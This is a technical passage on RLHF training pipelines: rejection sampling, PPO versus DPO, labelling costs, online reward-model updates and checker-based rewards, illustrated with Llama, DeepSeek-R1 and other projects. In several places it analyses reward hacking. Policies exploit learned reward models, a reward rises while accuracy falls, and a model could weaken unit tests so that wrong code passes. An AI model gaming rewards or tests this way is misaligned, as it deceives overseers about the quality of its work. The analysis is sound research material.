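PPO can reinforce a good response only after the policy has produced it. If 2% of the policy's responses to a prompt are good, a set of 16 samples has a 28% chance of including at least one. Rejection sampling finds these responses and SFT makes them more common, so PPO has more to reinforce. For DPO, fine-tuning on the selected responses also gives a reference policy that already answers in the right format.

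PPO and DPO come afterwards because they also train the policy against bad responses, which SFT on winners does only indirectly.

Over several rounds, the steps form a cycle. PPO or DPO improves the policy, and the next round's rejection sampling draws responses from it, which carry the improvement over as training data for a restarted model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes this arrangement for a model that controls physical agents. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four responses per prompt, filtered them into about a million examples, and fine-tuned the clean pretrained model on these. A second stage of reinforcement learning then started from the fine-tuned model.

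Some pipelines use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends starting with SFT because it is cheap and teaches the model to make attempts worth grading. DPO comes next, to establish taste and safety before reinforcement learning optimizes heavily for task success. Reinforcement learning comes last because it is the most expensive and fragile stage. This advice is plausible, but reinforcement learning can still weaken the taste and safety learned through DPO if the task reward doesn't measure them.

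### What the missing ablations leave open

Neither Llama paper tests the order of the steps. For Llama 2, Meta did not publish results for PPO without rejection sampling, or for further rejection sampling with the same compute as PPO. The versions also differed in much more than the training method. Later versions used more comparisons and harder prompts, and after version 3 Meta added a technique to help the model remember instructions throughout a conversation.

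For Llama 3, Meta tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions, but gives no figures. *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter post, mentions private reports from others in the industry that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", but doesn't name the tests. Timing may also have contributed to the switch from PPO to DPO, since the DPO paper appeared only two months before Llama 2's release.

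Aneesh and colleagues tested whether rejection sampling is needed before DPO on their chemistry task. After learning from the stronger model, each Qwen model went through rejection sampling with eight samples per reaction, then DPO. They checked the predicted product instead of using a reward model.

| Accuracy after each stage | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the stronger model | 31.0% | 79.0% |
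| Rejection sampling | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

Skipping rejection sampling and going straight to DPO gave the smaller model only about half of the 11.8-point gain, but made no measurable difference for the larger model. This is because the models differed in how often they already answered the training reactions correctly. Before rejection sampling, 16.6% of the smaller model's samples were correct, so selection had a lot to improve. The larger model's samples were already 85.8% correct, and few reactions produced the mixture of right and wrong answers that both rejection sampling and DPO need.

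A team can measure this success rate before deciding whether to add a rejection sampling stage. If it has a reward model instead of a checker, it can use the gap between the best and median scores for each prompt as a rougher guide. The experiment covers one task with one training run per configuration, so it doesn't establish the best order of steps for general chat models.

A fuller test would train several models with different combinations and orders of stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that in a single sequence, the effect of one stage can't be separated from what the model inherited from earlier stages. The study compares SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The same design for Llama 2 would need rejection sampling alone, PPO alone, and the two combined in either order, all with the same reward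 model and a similar amount of computation.

### The cost of one round

Suppose a team runs one round with a 70-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size. It already has 80,000 comparisons and collects 20,000 more. It then draws 16 samples for each of 20,000 prompts. Prompts average 500 tokens, including any earlier conversation, and responses average 300.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) prices a human comparison at $1.30, an estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. The other prices are invented. A GPU costs $2.50 an hour, generates 500 tokens per second, and performs 400 trillion operations per second when training or scoring. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes two.

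| Item | Amount | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses to compare | 40,000 responses | 7 | $17 |
| Human labels | 20,000 comparisons | – | $26,000 |
| Reward model training | 100,000 comparisons, one pass | 47 | $117 |
| Sampling | 320,000 responses | 53 | $133 |
| Scoring | 320,000 responses | 25 | $62 |
| SFT | 20,000 selected responses, two passes | 9 | $23 |
| DPO | 20,000 new comparisons, one pass | 12 | $31 |

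Labels account for over 98% of the total cost. The real share could be higher, because $1.30 per comparison covers only the crowdworkers' pay and specialists cost more. Even at this low price, Llama 2's comparisons would have cost about $1.8 million.

A team rarely gets every step right the first time, and averaging models, as Meta did for Llama 3, requires several runs. If the team repeats everything except the labelling 20 times, computation costs about $7,300 and labels still make up 78% of the total. Saving on samples makes little sense at these prices, since doubling n from 16 to 32 adds $195, the price of 150 comparisons. The reward model's errors, rather than the budget, limit n.

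At Llama 2's speed of 330 seconds per iteration, 300 PPO iterations take 27.5 hours. On 64 GPUs, another invented figure, that is 1,760 GPU-hours, or $4,400. One PPO run would cost over 11 times as much as all the computation in the table, and 20 runs would cost more than three times as much as the labels. Because DPO costs less, a team can try many more settings per round.

AI labels can cost less than the computation in the table. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model and had a larger model judge the responses, for about one cent per comparison. At that price, 20,000 comparisons cost about $200.

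They then trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT and DPO on either human or synthetic data. On helpfulness, a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic comparisons produced most of the possible gain, and results then levelled off or declined. Spending $1,000 on human comparisons helped little, but spending $13,000 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data remained worse than synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was no better than spending it all on the better one.

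That study trained policies on fixed datasets, without a reward model or repeated rounds, so it doesn't measure how much human labels help correct a reward model's mistakes on the latest policy's responses, which is their main purpose in a refresh.

Long responses make sampling expensive. If the policy writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning per response instead of 300, generating the 320,000 samples costs about $8,900, even at the same number of tokens per second. Doubling n then costs as much as another 6,800 human comparisons. Software can reduce this cost. Llama 3's developers more than doubled their sampling speed with PagedAttention, which manages GPU memory and lets all the samples for one prompt share the prompt's stored computations.

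## Updating the reward model during policy training

When RLHF runs in separate rounds, the reward model stays fixed during each round while the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. A team can instead update the reward model every few policy steps. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 but then recommended finishing one model before training the other. Newer methods again update the reward model during policy training, and some do so without new labels.

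### The loop and its danger

A continuous pipeline repeats four short operations, often thousands of times:

1. The policy samples responses to a small batch of prompts.
2. A labeller, a checker or some other source grades some of these responses.
3. The reward model takes one or a few gradient steps on the grades.
4. The updated reward model scores responses, and the policy takes one or a few gradient steps.

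*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised version that adds one comparison per step and refits the reward model to all comparisons so far. The refit also favours reward models under which some policy could score highly. This optimism leads the policy to try responses whose reward is uncertain, and the next comparisons show whether those responses were good. Refitting a large model at every step would take too much compute, so practical methods usually take a gradient step on the newest batch alone.

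If the reward model is frozen, a rise in the average score can only come from the policy. If both models are updated, the score may have risen because the policy improved, because the reward model now gives higher scores to the same responses, or because both models shifted towards the same error.

The earlier length example, in which the overlong response A scores 2.2 and the better response B scores 1.5, shows how such drift starts. Suppose the pipeline has no labeller and counts the higher-scoring response as the winner. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the length weight from 0.60 to 0.67 and lowers the quality weight from 1 to 0.98. A's lead grows from 0.70 to 0.84, the policy writes longer answers, and the next step repeats the error. If a labeller prefers B instead, the same step cuts the length weight from 0.60 to 0.47, which starts to correct the error.

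Drift can also occur when every grade is correct, if the policy and reward model share weights. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, added one small set of weights to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained those weights to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair failing ones. Unit tests supplied the rewards and labels. Over six iterations, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%, while accuracy on a separate coding benchmark fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. After five iterations, the model's KL divergence from the original was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs.

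The drop in accuracy was four problems out of 164 in a single run, so the difference in divergence is the firmer result. The training loss also weighted repair 20 times as heavily as judging. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risk of mixing tasks in one set of weights than of how learned rewards behave. Keeping the policy and reward model separate avoids this problem.

### Fresh labels

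*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a separate, much larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labellers. For each of 64 prompts, the policy sampled 16 responses and the simulated labeller compared two of them. The reward model took one gradient step on these labels. The policy then trained on pairs of responses to the same prompts and to 64 further unlabelled prompts.

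The full method also chooses which two of the 16 responses to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, and trains them on the same labels. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every network predicts the probability that one response wins. The labeller gets the pair for which predictions vary most between networks.

A pair is selected when the predictions of the 100 networks vary widely. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the pair is not selected. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

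With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels in a single round, with every comparison drawn from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also tested repeated rounds, retraining both models from their starting points on all the data so far after every 25,600 labels. This also did much better than the single round. They note that shorter rounds bring larger gains, but argue for continuous updates because retraining from scratch so often takes a lot of compute. Separate rounds could therefore probably achieve part of the tenfold saving in labels.

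The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels. It fits each method's win rate after n labels with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between methods. Under this formula, the number of ordinary labels needed to match the new method grows as a power of n. Going from 200,000 matched by 20,000 to a billion matched by a million requires a power of about 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The experiments stop at 200,000 labels, so the tenfold figure is a measurement and the thousandfold figure is a guess about the shape of two curves.

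Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the policy's update. Ordinarily, a response that the reward model expects to win with probability p gets an update of strength p − 1/2. If p is 70% for one response, it gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The new method adds a small positive constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to both. For example, a constant of 0.05 would change the updates to +0.25 and −0.15. This method gave better results than lowering the learning rate or going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse.

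The nudge is effectively a small amount of SFT on the policy's own samples. If those samples came from the policy's full distribution, its effect would average out to zero. But they were drawn from only the five most probable tokens at each position, so the nudge probably moves probability away from unlikely tokens, where a policy can degrade. The change left the reward model's training unchanged, so fresh labels alone had not been enough to keep the loop stable.

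The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than the single round but clearly worse than the version with a reward model. A likely reason is that a reward model lets the policy train on more pairs per label. In the full loop, 64 labels support policy updates on 128 prompts, with several pairs for each prompt. Without a reward model, each label trains the policy only on its own pair.

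The simulated labeller answered instantly and by a fixed standard. Collecting 200,000 comparisons in batches of 64 means stopping training 3,125 times. If people took ten minutes over each batch, training would pause for about 22 days in total. Since companies usually deliver human labels in much larger batches, this method currently suits AI judges and live user feedback better than contract labelling.

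### Correct answers and stored critiques

A program can immediately check the final answer to a mathematics problem for every sample, which provides new information at each training step with little extra computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, used such checks to update a reward model that scores unfinished solutions. The model learns to predict whether the policy will reach the correct answer from each partial solution. It is trained on the policy's complete solutions, with every partial version of a solution labelled by whether the final answer was correct.

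A reward model that predicts whether the policy will finish a half-written solution correctly has to change with the policy. A weak policy might succeed 20% of the time and a stronger one 60%, so a frozen reward model becomes wrong even about text it has already seen. A reward model that predicts which of two fixed summaries people prefer does not have this problem.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, simply training the reward model on each new batch soon drove its accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced outcomes. If the policy solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts, for example, the reward model can lower its loss by giving every attempt a high score, without learning what was wrong with the failed attempt.

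They made two corrections. The first gives each correct attempt a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ, where μ is the share of attempts that are correct. In the example, the seven correct attempts get 0.125 each and the wrong one gets 0.875, so the two groups have equal total weight. The second adds log(μ/(1 − μ)), here 1.95, to the reward model's score before calculating the loss. A score of zero then predicts 87.5% success, and the model only has to learn what makes an attempt better or worse than usual for that problem.

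Either correction stabilised training, but using both worked best and beat the frozen reward model. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two together raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4% to 16.7%. Even the unbalanced version beat GRPO with answer checks alone, which scored 14.5%. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the policy's reward always included the answer check, which limits the damage a bad reward model can do.

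Tasks without a single correct answer need another source of information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a policy to judge pairs of responses by writing a critique and picking the better one. With only two options, a judge can pick correctly for bad reasons, and 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore gave the policy extra reward when its critique made the same main points as a human one.

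Only part of the data had human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, predicts this reward for the rest. At every step, GPT-5-mini compares the policy's newest critiques with the stored human ones, MetaRM trains on the results, and the updated MetaRM scores the critiques that have no human counterpart. In tests during training, this online version stayed accurate, while a frozen version that started at about the same accuracy steadily got worse. Judges trained with the online version also did better than those trained with the frozen one.

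This works because a program can use one human critique to grade any number of new outputs. A stored comparison labels only the two responses the person saw, but a stored critique identifies the points that matter, and the program can look for them in whatever the policy writes next. But the grading is imperfect: in a test on just 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini's method agreed with the researchers' judgements on 86%. MetaRM will learn any consistent mistakes in the grading.

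The added time was modest. With grading running alongside sampling, a training step took 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for one trained only on correct choices. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

### Old comparisons used differently

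Labels, answer checks and human critiques can all provide evidence that the reward model is wrong. Without new evidence of this kind, any correction has to rely on the old comparisons or on an assumption about responses those comparisons don't cover.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons towards the current policy's output. This uses no new labels, but the policy's probabilities add information about where the reward model needs to be accurate.

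The method depends on the old data containing relevant responses. In the length example, no weighting can show how people judge an answer with 200 extra words if no comparison includes one. The paper's error bound reflects a similar limitation. It is proportional to W/√N, where N is the number of comparisons and W is the largest weight any of them can have. If the new policy equals best-of-16 from the old one, a single response can become up to 16 times as likely, so a pair can have a weight of up to 256. Keeping the bound as tight as with equal weights then takes about 65,000 times as many comparisons. This helps explain why the practical version keeps its weights nearly equal.

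Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add an assumption instead. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model before policy training begins. At each step, best-of-n selects responses from the starting policy with the current reward model, and the reward model's weights move to reduce

average score of selected responses − average score of reference responses + c × loss on the old comparisons.

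The first two terms lower the scores of the responses that best-of-n selects, and the last term keeps scores high where the old comparisons support them. The constant c sets how strongly those comparisons limit this reduction.

PET could repair the length error. Best-of-n selects long answers, so the first terms push the length weight down. The old comparisons do little to counter this, because their responses differ by only about 20 words. But PET lowers any score that the data do not support, so it would also push the weight down if people really did prefer long answers. This pessimism is the opposite of the optimism in the idealised loop, and it suits a team that cannot collect new labels to find out whether an uncertain response is good.

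Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows AI-judged win rates against human-written summaries and how far each PPO policy moved.

| PPO training | Ordinary reward model | PET reward model |
|---|---|---|
| With a KL penalty | 40.2% at 9 nats | 36.0% at 12 nats |
| Without a KL penalty | 7.2% at 193 nats | 40.8% at 114 nats |

PET prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred without the penalty, which supports the claim that PET removes exploitable errors. However, the best PET policy was only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a penalty. For best-of-64, which has no penalty to tune, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Since PET finishes before policy training starts, a team could add it to a separate round, right after refreshing the reward model.

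### The reward model's own scores as labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as a new input. These are the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as winner and loser, and trains the added layers and the scoring layer on these pairs. A second loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt.

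The hidden states give the reward model new information, but it learns how to use them from labels it produced itself. These labels can still help against random errors. Suppose quality and scoring noise have equal spread, so that the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks its highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses, it will rank those two correctly about 96% of the time. A model that learns from these easier pairs, and can't reproduce the noise, may then rank ordinary pairs better than before. The labels are unlikely to correct a consistent error, though. If the reward model favours length, its top responses tend to be long, so the labels favour length too, and the hidden states give the new layers another way to detect length.

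The experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The dialogue figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The summarisation policy had 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
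| Scoring layer trained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Training on self-generated labels alone helped on one task and hurt on the other, while adding the hidden states helped on both. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise in the dialogue test lowered the win rate to 25.4%. This shows that the hidden states contain useful information about the responses, but not that the gain comes from following the policy in real time. A comparison with hidden states from the frozen starting policy would test that more directly. The researchers also cite higher reward during training, but this is weak evidence because the reward model itself had changed.

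Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use no extra input in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score clearly above this prediction as good and those clearly below it as bad, and leaves out the rest. Training then pushes the two groups' scores further apart. If either group is empty, SAVE skips the prompt.

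Under certain conditions, training the policy provably leads it to responses where the reward model's errors are large. These responses are especially useful to label. But when the reward model overrates one of them, SAVE is likely to label it good, which leaves the error uncorrected.

The table shows average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks, with responses from two policies. The reward model's accuracy started at 76.0%, and further training on existing comparisons raised it to 76.4%.

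| Update during policy training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Good or bad relative to the group's actual average | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The highest-against-lowest rule, which R2M also uses for its labels, produced almost no gain here. Using the group's actual average instead of a predicted one lost about seven points, probably because some responses always fall below the actual average, even when all of them are good. SAVE itself gained about one point, and a third to a half of that gain remained when the policy did not change. A modest reduction in random error explains these results better than a correction of errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

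Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested R2M. With GRPO and the Qwen2.5-3B policy, it raised the length-adjusted win rate by 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 points for the same policy in the original R2M paper. The two tests used different reward models and opponents, so the smaller gain does not contradict the larger one, but the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, go furthest by using a single model as both policy and judge. Over several iterations, the model grades its own responses and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. This can work if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, because training then brings the quality of its answers closer to that of its judgments. However, the loop has no way to detect errors in those judgments.

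Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can raise or lower accuracy. If the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, training pushes that towards 100%, but if it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, training pushes accuracy towards zero. Gao, Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and colleagues that found this pattern in rewards derived from a model's own outputs or confidence. Such rewards mostly strengthened the model's existing tendencies, and early gains often reversed when its confidence did not match correctness.

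### Continuous updates or separate rounds

The case for continuous updates is strongest when reliable grades arrive automatically at every step and the policy trains for hundreds of steps. Answer checks and stored critiques provide such grades, and in both experiments that used them, a well-designed online update beat a frozen reward model. Fresh comparisons can also work if the labeller is fast enough.

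Rejection sampling gains less from updates to the reward model during training. The policy does not change while the team samples and scores responses, so the reward model can't become outdated during that time. Updating it midway would only leave early and late responses scored by different models, and the team would have to rescore the whole pool.

Some frozen reward models also remain usable for longer than the general argument would lead us to expect. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* graded responses to questions with definite answers. It needed no updates during the short training run, and the policy's longer responses did not earn higher rewards.

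Separate rounds remain the better default for human labels. The labels arrive in batches, and working in rounds gives the team time to find careless labelling before it affects the policy. The team can also retrain the reward model from scratch on the pooled comparisons, whereas a stream of single gradient steps uses each label once and may partly overwrite what the model learned earlier.

SAVE offers some direct support for separating reward model updates from the final policy's training. Wang, Wu and colleagues froze the improved reward model and trained a new policy against it. The new policy had a higher length-adjusted win rate than the one trained alongside the reward model, at 20.2% versus 17.9% for the smaller policy and 54.2% versus 53.3% for the larger one. A team can therefore update the reward model continuously during one run, discard that run's policy, and train the final policy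 against the frozen reward model.

If the team does keep updating both the policy and the reward model, it should store a frozen copy of the original reward model and regularly test both versions of the reward model on newly labelled responses from the current policy. In the Llama experiment, such a test would have shown early that the naively updated reward model was failing, and the team could have replaced it with the frozen copy.

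## When a checker can replace the reward model

A *checker* is a program or rule that tests whether a response is correct. It might compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run generated code against unit tests. Where a checker exists, it can replace the reward model in rejection sampling, and the team fine-tunes the policy on the responses that pass. The checker needs no human comparisons and doesn't need retraining between rounds.

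### Choosing among the responses that pass

A pass-or-fail checker gives many responses the same score. If 12 of 16 responses to an easy problem pass and only 1 of 16 responses to a hard problem does, keeping every pass gives the easy problem twelve times the weight. Capping the number of responses kept per prompt limits this imbalance, but the team then needs a second criterion to choose among the passing responses.

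*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to analyse weather data, keeping only attempts that earned full credit and used the tool the question required. It selected at most two of these per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, turns and tokens.

Preferring short responses saves compute and discourages padding. But when a model can guess the answer to a question, this preference can select guesses over worked solutions, because guesses are usually shorter. A model also learns more from two solutions that use different methods than from two near-copies, so a team can group the passing solutions by method and take one from each group.

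Simple rules can handle some matters of style, for example by removing responses that mix languages. A reward model can handle the rest by ranking only the responses that passed the checker. Its errors may then favour a badly written correct answer, but a wrong answer can enter the training set only if it passed the checker.

### Which errors disappear

Best-of-n with a learned reward model tends to select overrated responses, and a larger n makes this worse. A checker only passes or fails a response, so drawing more samples does not select for a more extreme error. As with sampling to a threshold, if a share w of the policy's responses pass, the distribution of passing responses is log(1/w) nats from the policy. With w at 25%, that is 1.4 nats, whether the team draws 16 samples or 16,000. As the policy improves, w approaches 100% and this distance approaches zero.

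A checker also doesn't become outdated in the way a reward model does as the policy's writing changes. A correct answer to a fixed problem is still correct in the tenth round, so the team can compare pass rates between rounds and keep old passing responses without scoring them again.

### Weak tests and lucky answers

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the tests wrongly accept a share f of its incorrect programs. The share of passing programs that are correct is then

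p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If 10% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 10%), then 98% of passing programs are correct on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time, but only 34% are correct on one it solves 5% of the time. Sixteen samples of the harder problem still have a 92% chance of including a pass. Weak tests therefore harm training most on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn. If the wrong programs share a trick, such as returning the exact values the tests expect, fine-tuning makes the trick more common and raises f, which is another case of overoptimisation, with the test suite as the proxy.

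Programmed rewards can fail badly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Checkers can also be too strict. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, removed every reasoning and coding problem on which a strong model never earned a reward, since the problem or its test might be faulty. This filter catches tests that reject every answer, but not tests that accept wrong ones.

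Even a perfect answer check can pass bad reasoning. On a question with four options, a random guess is correct 25% of the time, so at least one of four guesses is correct 68% of the time. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes three filters: the answer has to pass the check, a language model rates the reasoning for coherence and for its use of the image, and the selection favours questions on which the samples agree. Favouring agreement helps exclude lucky guesses, because four independent guesses are all correct only 0.4% of the time. However, it also makes the selection less likely to include hard questions that the policy can solve without guessing, but only one time in four.

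### What a checker cannot see

Correctness tests don't measure tone, judgement or safety unless someone writes a test for them. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a coding model from the software company JetBrains that had no separately trained reward model. To keep a reward model's noise out of training, they chose prompts whose answers they could check. Their checkers included a language model that graded free-form answers, so training still relied partly on learned judgement.

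One version of Mellum 2 was supposed to answer without visible reasoning, but in an early run it began filling its answers with phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". The checker did not penalise these phrases when the final answer was correct. The team then reduced the reward for correct responses that contained them. Near the end of training, maths responses contained 0.6 such phrases on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

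Safety also got worse. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the harmful response rate rose from 8.4% before reinforcement learning to 23.1% afterwards. For the version that reasons before answering, it rose from 12.2% to 20.6%. Kojic and colleagues compare this to how preference training can weaken refusals, but their reinforcement learning did not use a preference reward model. A simpler explanation is that the training mix covered coding, maths, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, with no separate category for safety. Training also had no KL penalty to keep the model near its earlier behaviour.

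### Why Llama 3 needed execution feedback

Llama 3's largest model did not benefit from training on its own generated code until Meta ran the programs to check them. If 70% of a model's programs are correct, training on all of them teaches it to produce roughly the same mix of correct and incorrect programs. Running the programs helps identify the correct ones.

Meta used automated checks to build about a million synthetic coding dialogues. The model wrote a solution to a problem, and a parser and a style checker looked for errors in it. The model also wrote unit tests, which ran with the solution. When something failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check entered the SFT data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision, so the feedback kept problems in the data that filtering alone would have removed.

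The procedure let the model change either the program or the test after a failure. Changing a faulty test is reasonable, but the model could also weaken a good test so that a wrong program passed. Tests from an independent source would prevent this.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek used checkers for most of the training of its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) outlines the process, and the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds many of the settings.

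DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would have taken substantial compute and complicated the pipeline. Using checkers removed the need to retrain a reward model for these tasks.

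R1 itself went through five stages:

1. **Initial SFT.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning. Lambert gives a much higher figure, over 100,000, and says they came from R1-Zero's filtered output.
2. **Reinforcement learning with checkers.** This stage added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.
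3. **Rejection sampling.** The policy from stage 2 generated several responses to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. Where fixed rules were not enough, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. The team also filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.
4. **SFT from the base model.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again, this time on 804,745 examples. About 78% were mathematics, code, science and logic. The rest were general tasks such as writing and translation, and partly came from DeepSeek-V3's existing SFT data.
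5. **Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards.** Checkers scored reasoning tasks, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general prompts.

The table shows the results, in percent, after each training stage. IFEval tests whether responses follow exact instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers them to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
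|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After initial SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkers | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After SFT on selected data | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning with checkers raised AIME accuracy by 15 points but AlpacaEval by less than 6. The final stage added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. Correctness rewards and preference rewards evidently improved mostly different abilities.

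DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it put little direct pressure on the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

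DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This limited the policy's exposure to the reward model instead of relying on repeated retraining. The final stage raised R1's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt format from the same benchmark. Some of that increase may therefore reflect the preferences of AI judges more than those of users.

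### Why the selected data retrain an earlier model

DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base rather than continuing from the stage 2 policy, much as Meta restarted every Llama round from the base model. This discarded unwanted changes to the weights and let the team teach reasoning and general tasks together, instead of adding general tasks to a policy that had specialised in reasoning.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives a similar reason for restarting between two stages of reinforcement learning. By the end of the first stage, the policy produced a narrow range of responses, and continuing to fine-tune it would have kept that range narrow. The team ran the cycle only once and found that sufficient.

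A restart needs enough data to rebuild what the policy had learned. The model trained on R1's initial SFT set scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the set's small size. The later set averaged about 5,400 tokens per example, or 4.3 billion in total, and the model trained on it matched R1-Zero. It also scored 4 points above the policy that had generated its reasoning examples, a difference of about one of AIME's 30 problems.

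These results show that a restart can preserve reasoning ability, but not that it works better than continuing. Comparing the two would require fine-tuning both the base model and the stage 2 policy on the same 804,745 examples. Rufus-Air's developers continued training instead, starting each of eight stages from the previous stage's model. They acknowledge that a later stage can undo earlier gains because it updates the same weights. The measured losses were small. For example, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 67.8% after the coding-agent stage and 65.6% in the final model.

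### Fixed reward models and judges in recent projects

Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained with recipes like R1's. Projects from 2026 vary in how they handle tasks that checkers can't cover.

Chang and colleagues ordered Rufus-Air's training stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. Mathematics and coding came first, with answer checks and unit tests providing the reward. Training against a learned reward model came last, so that the policy spent little time optimising against it. The team used an existing open reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and collected no new human labels.

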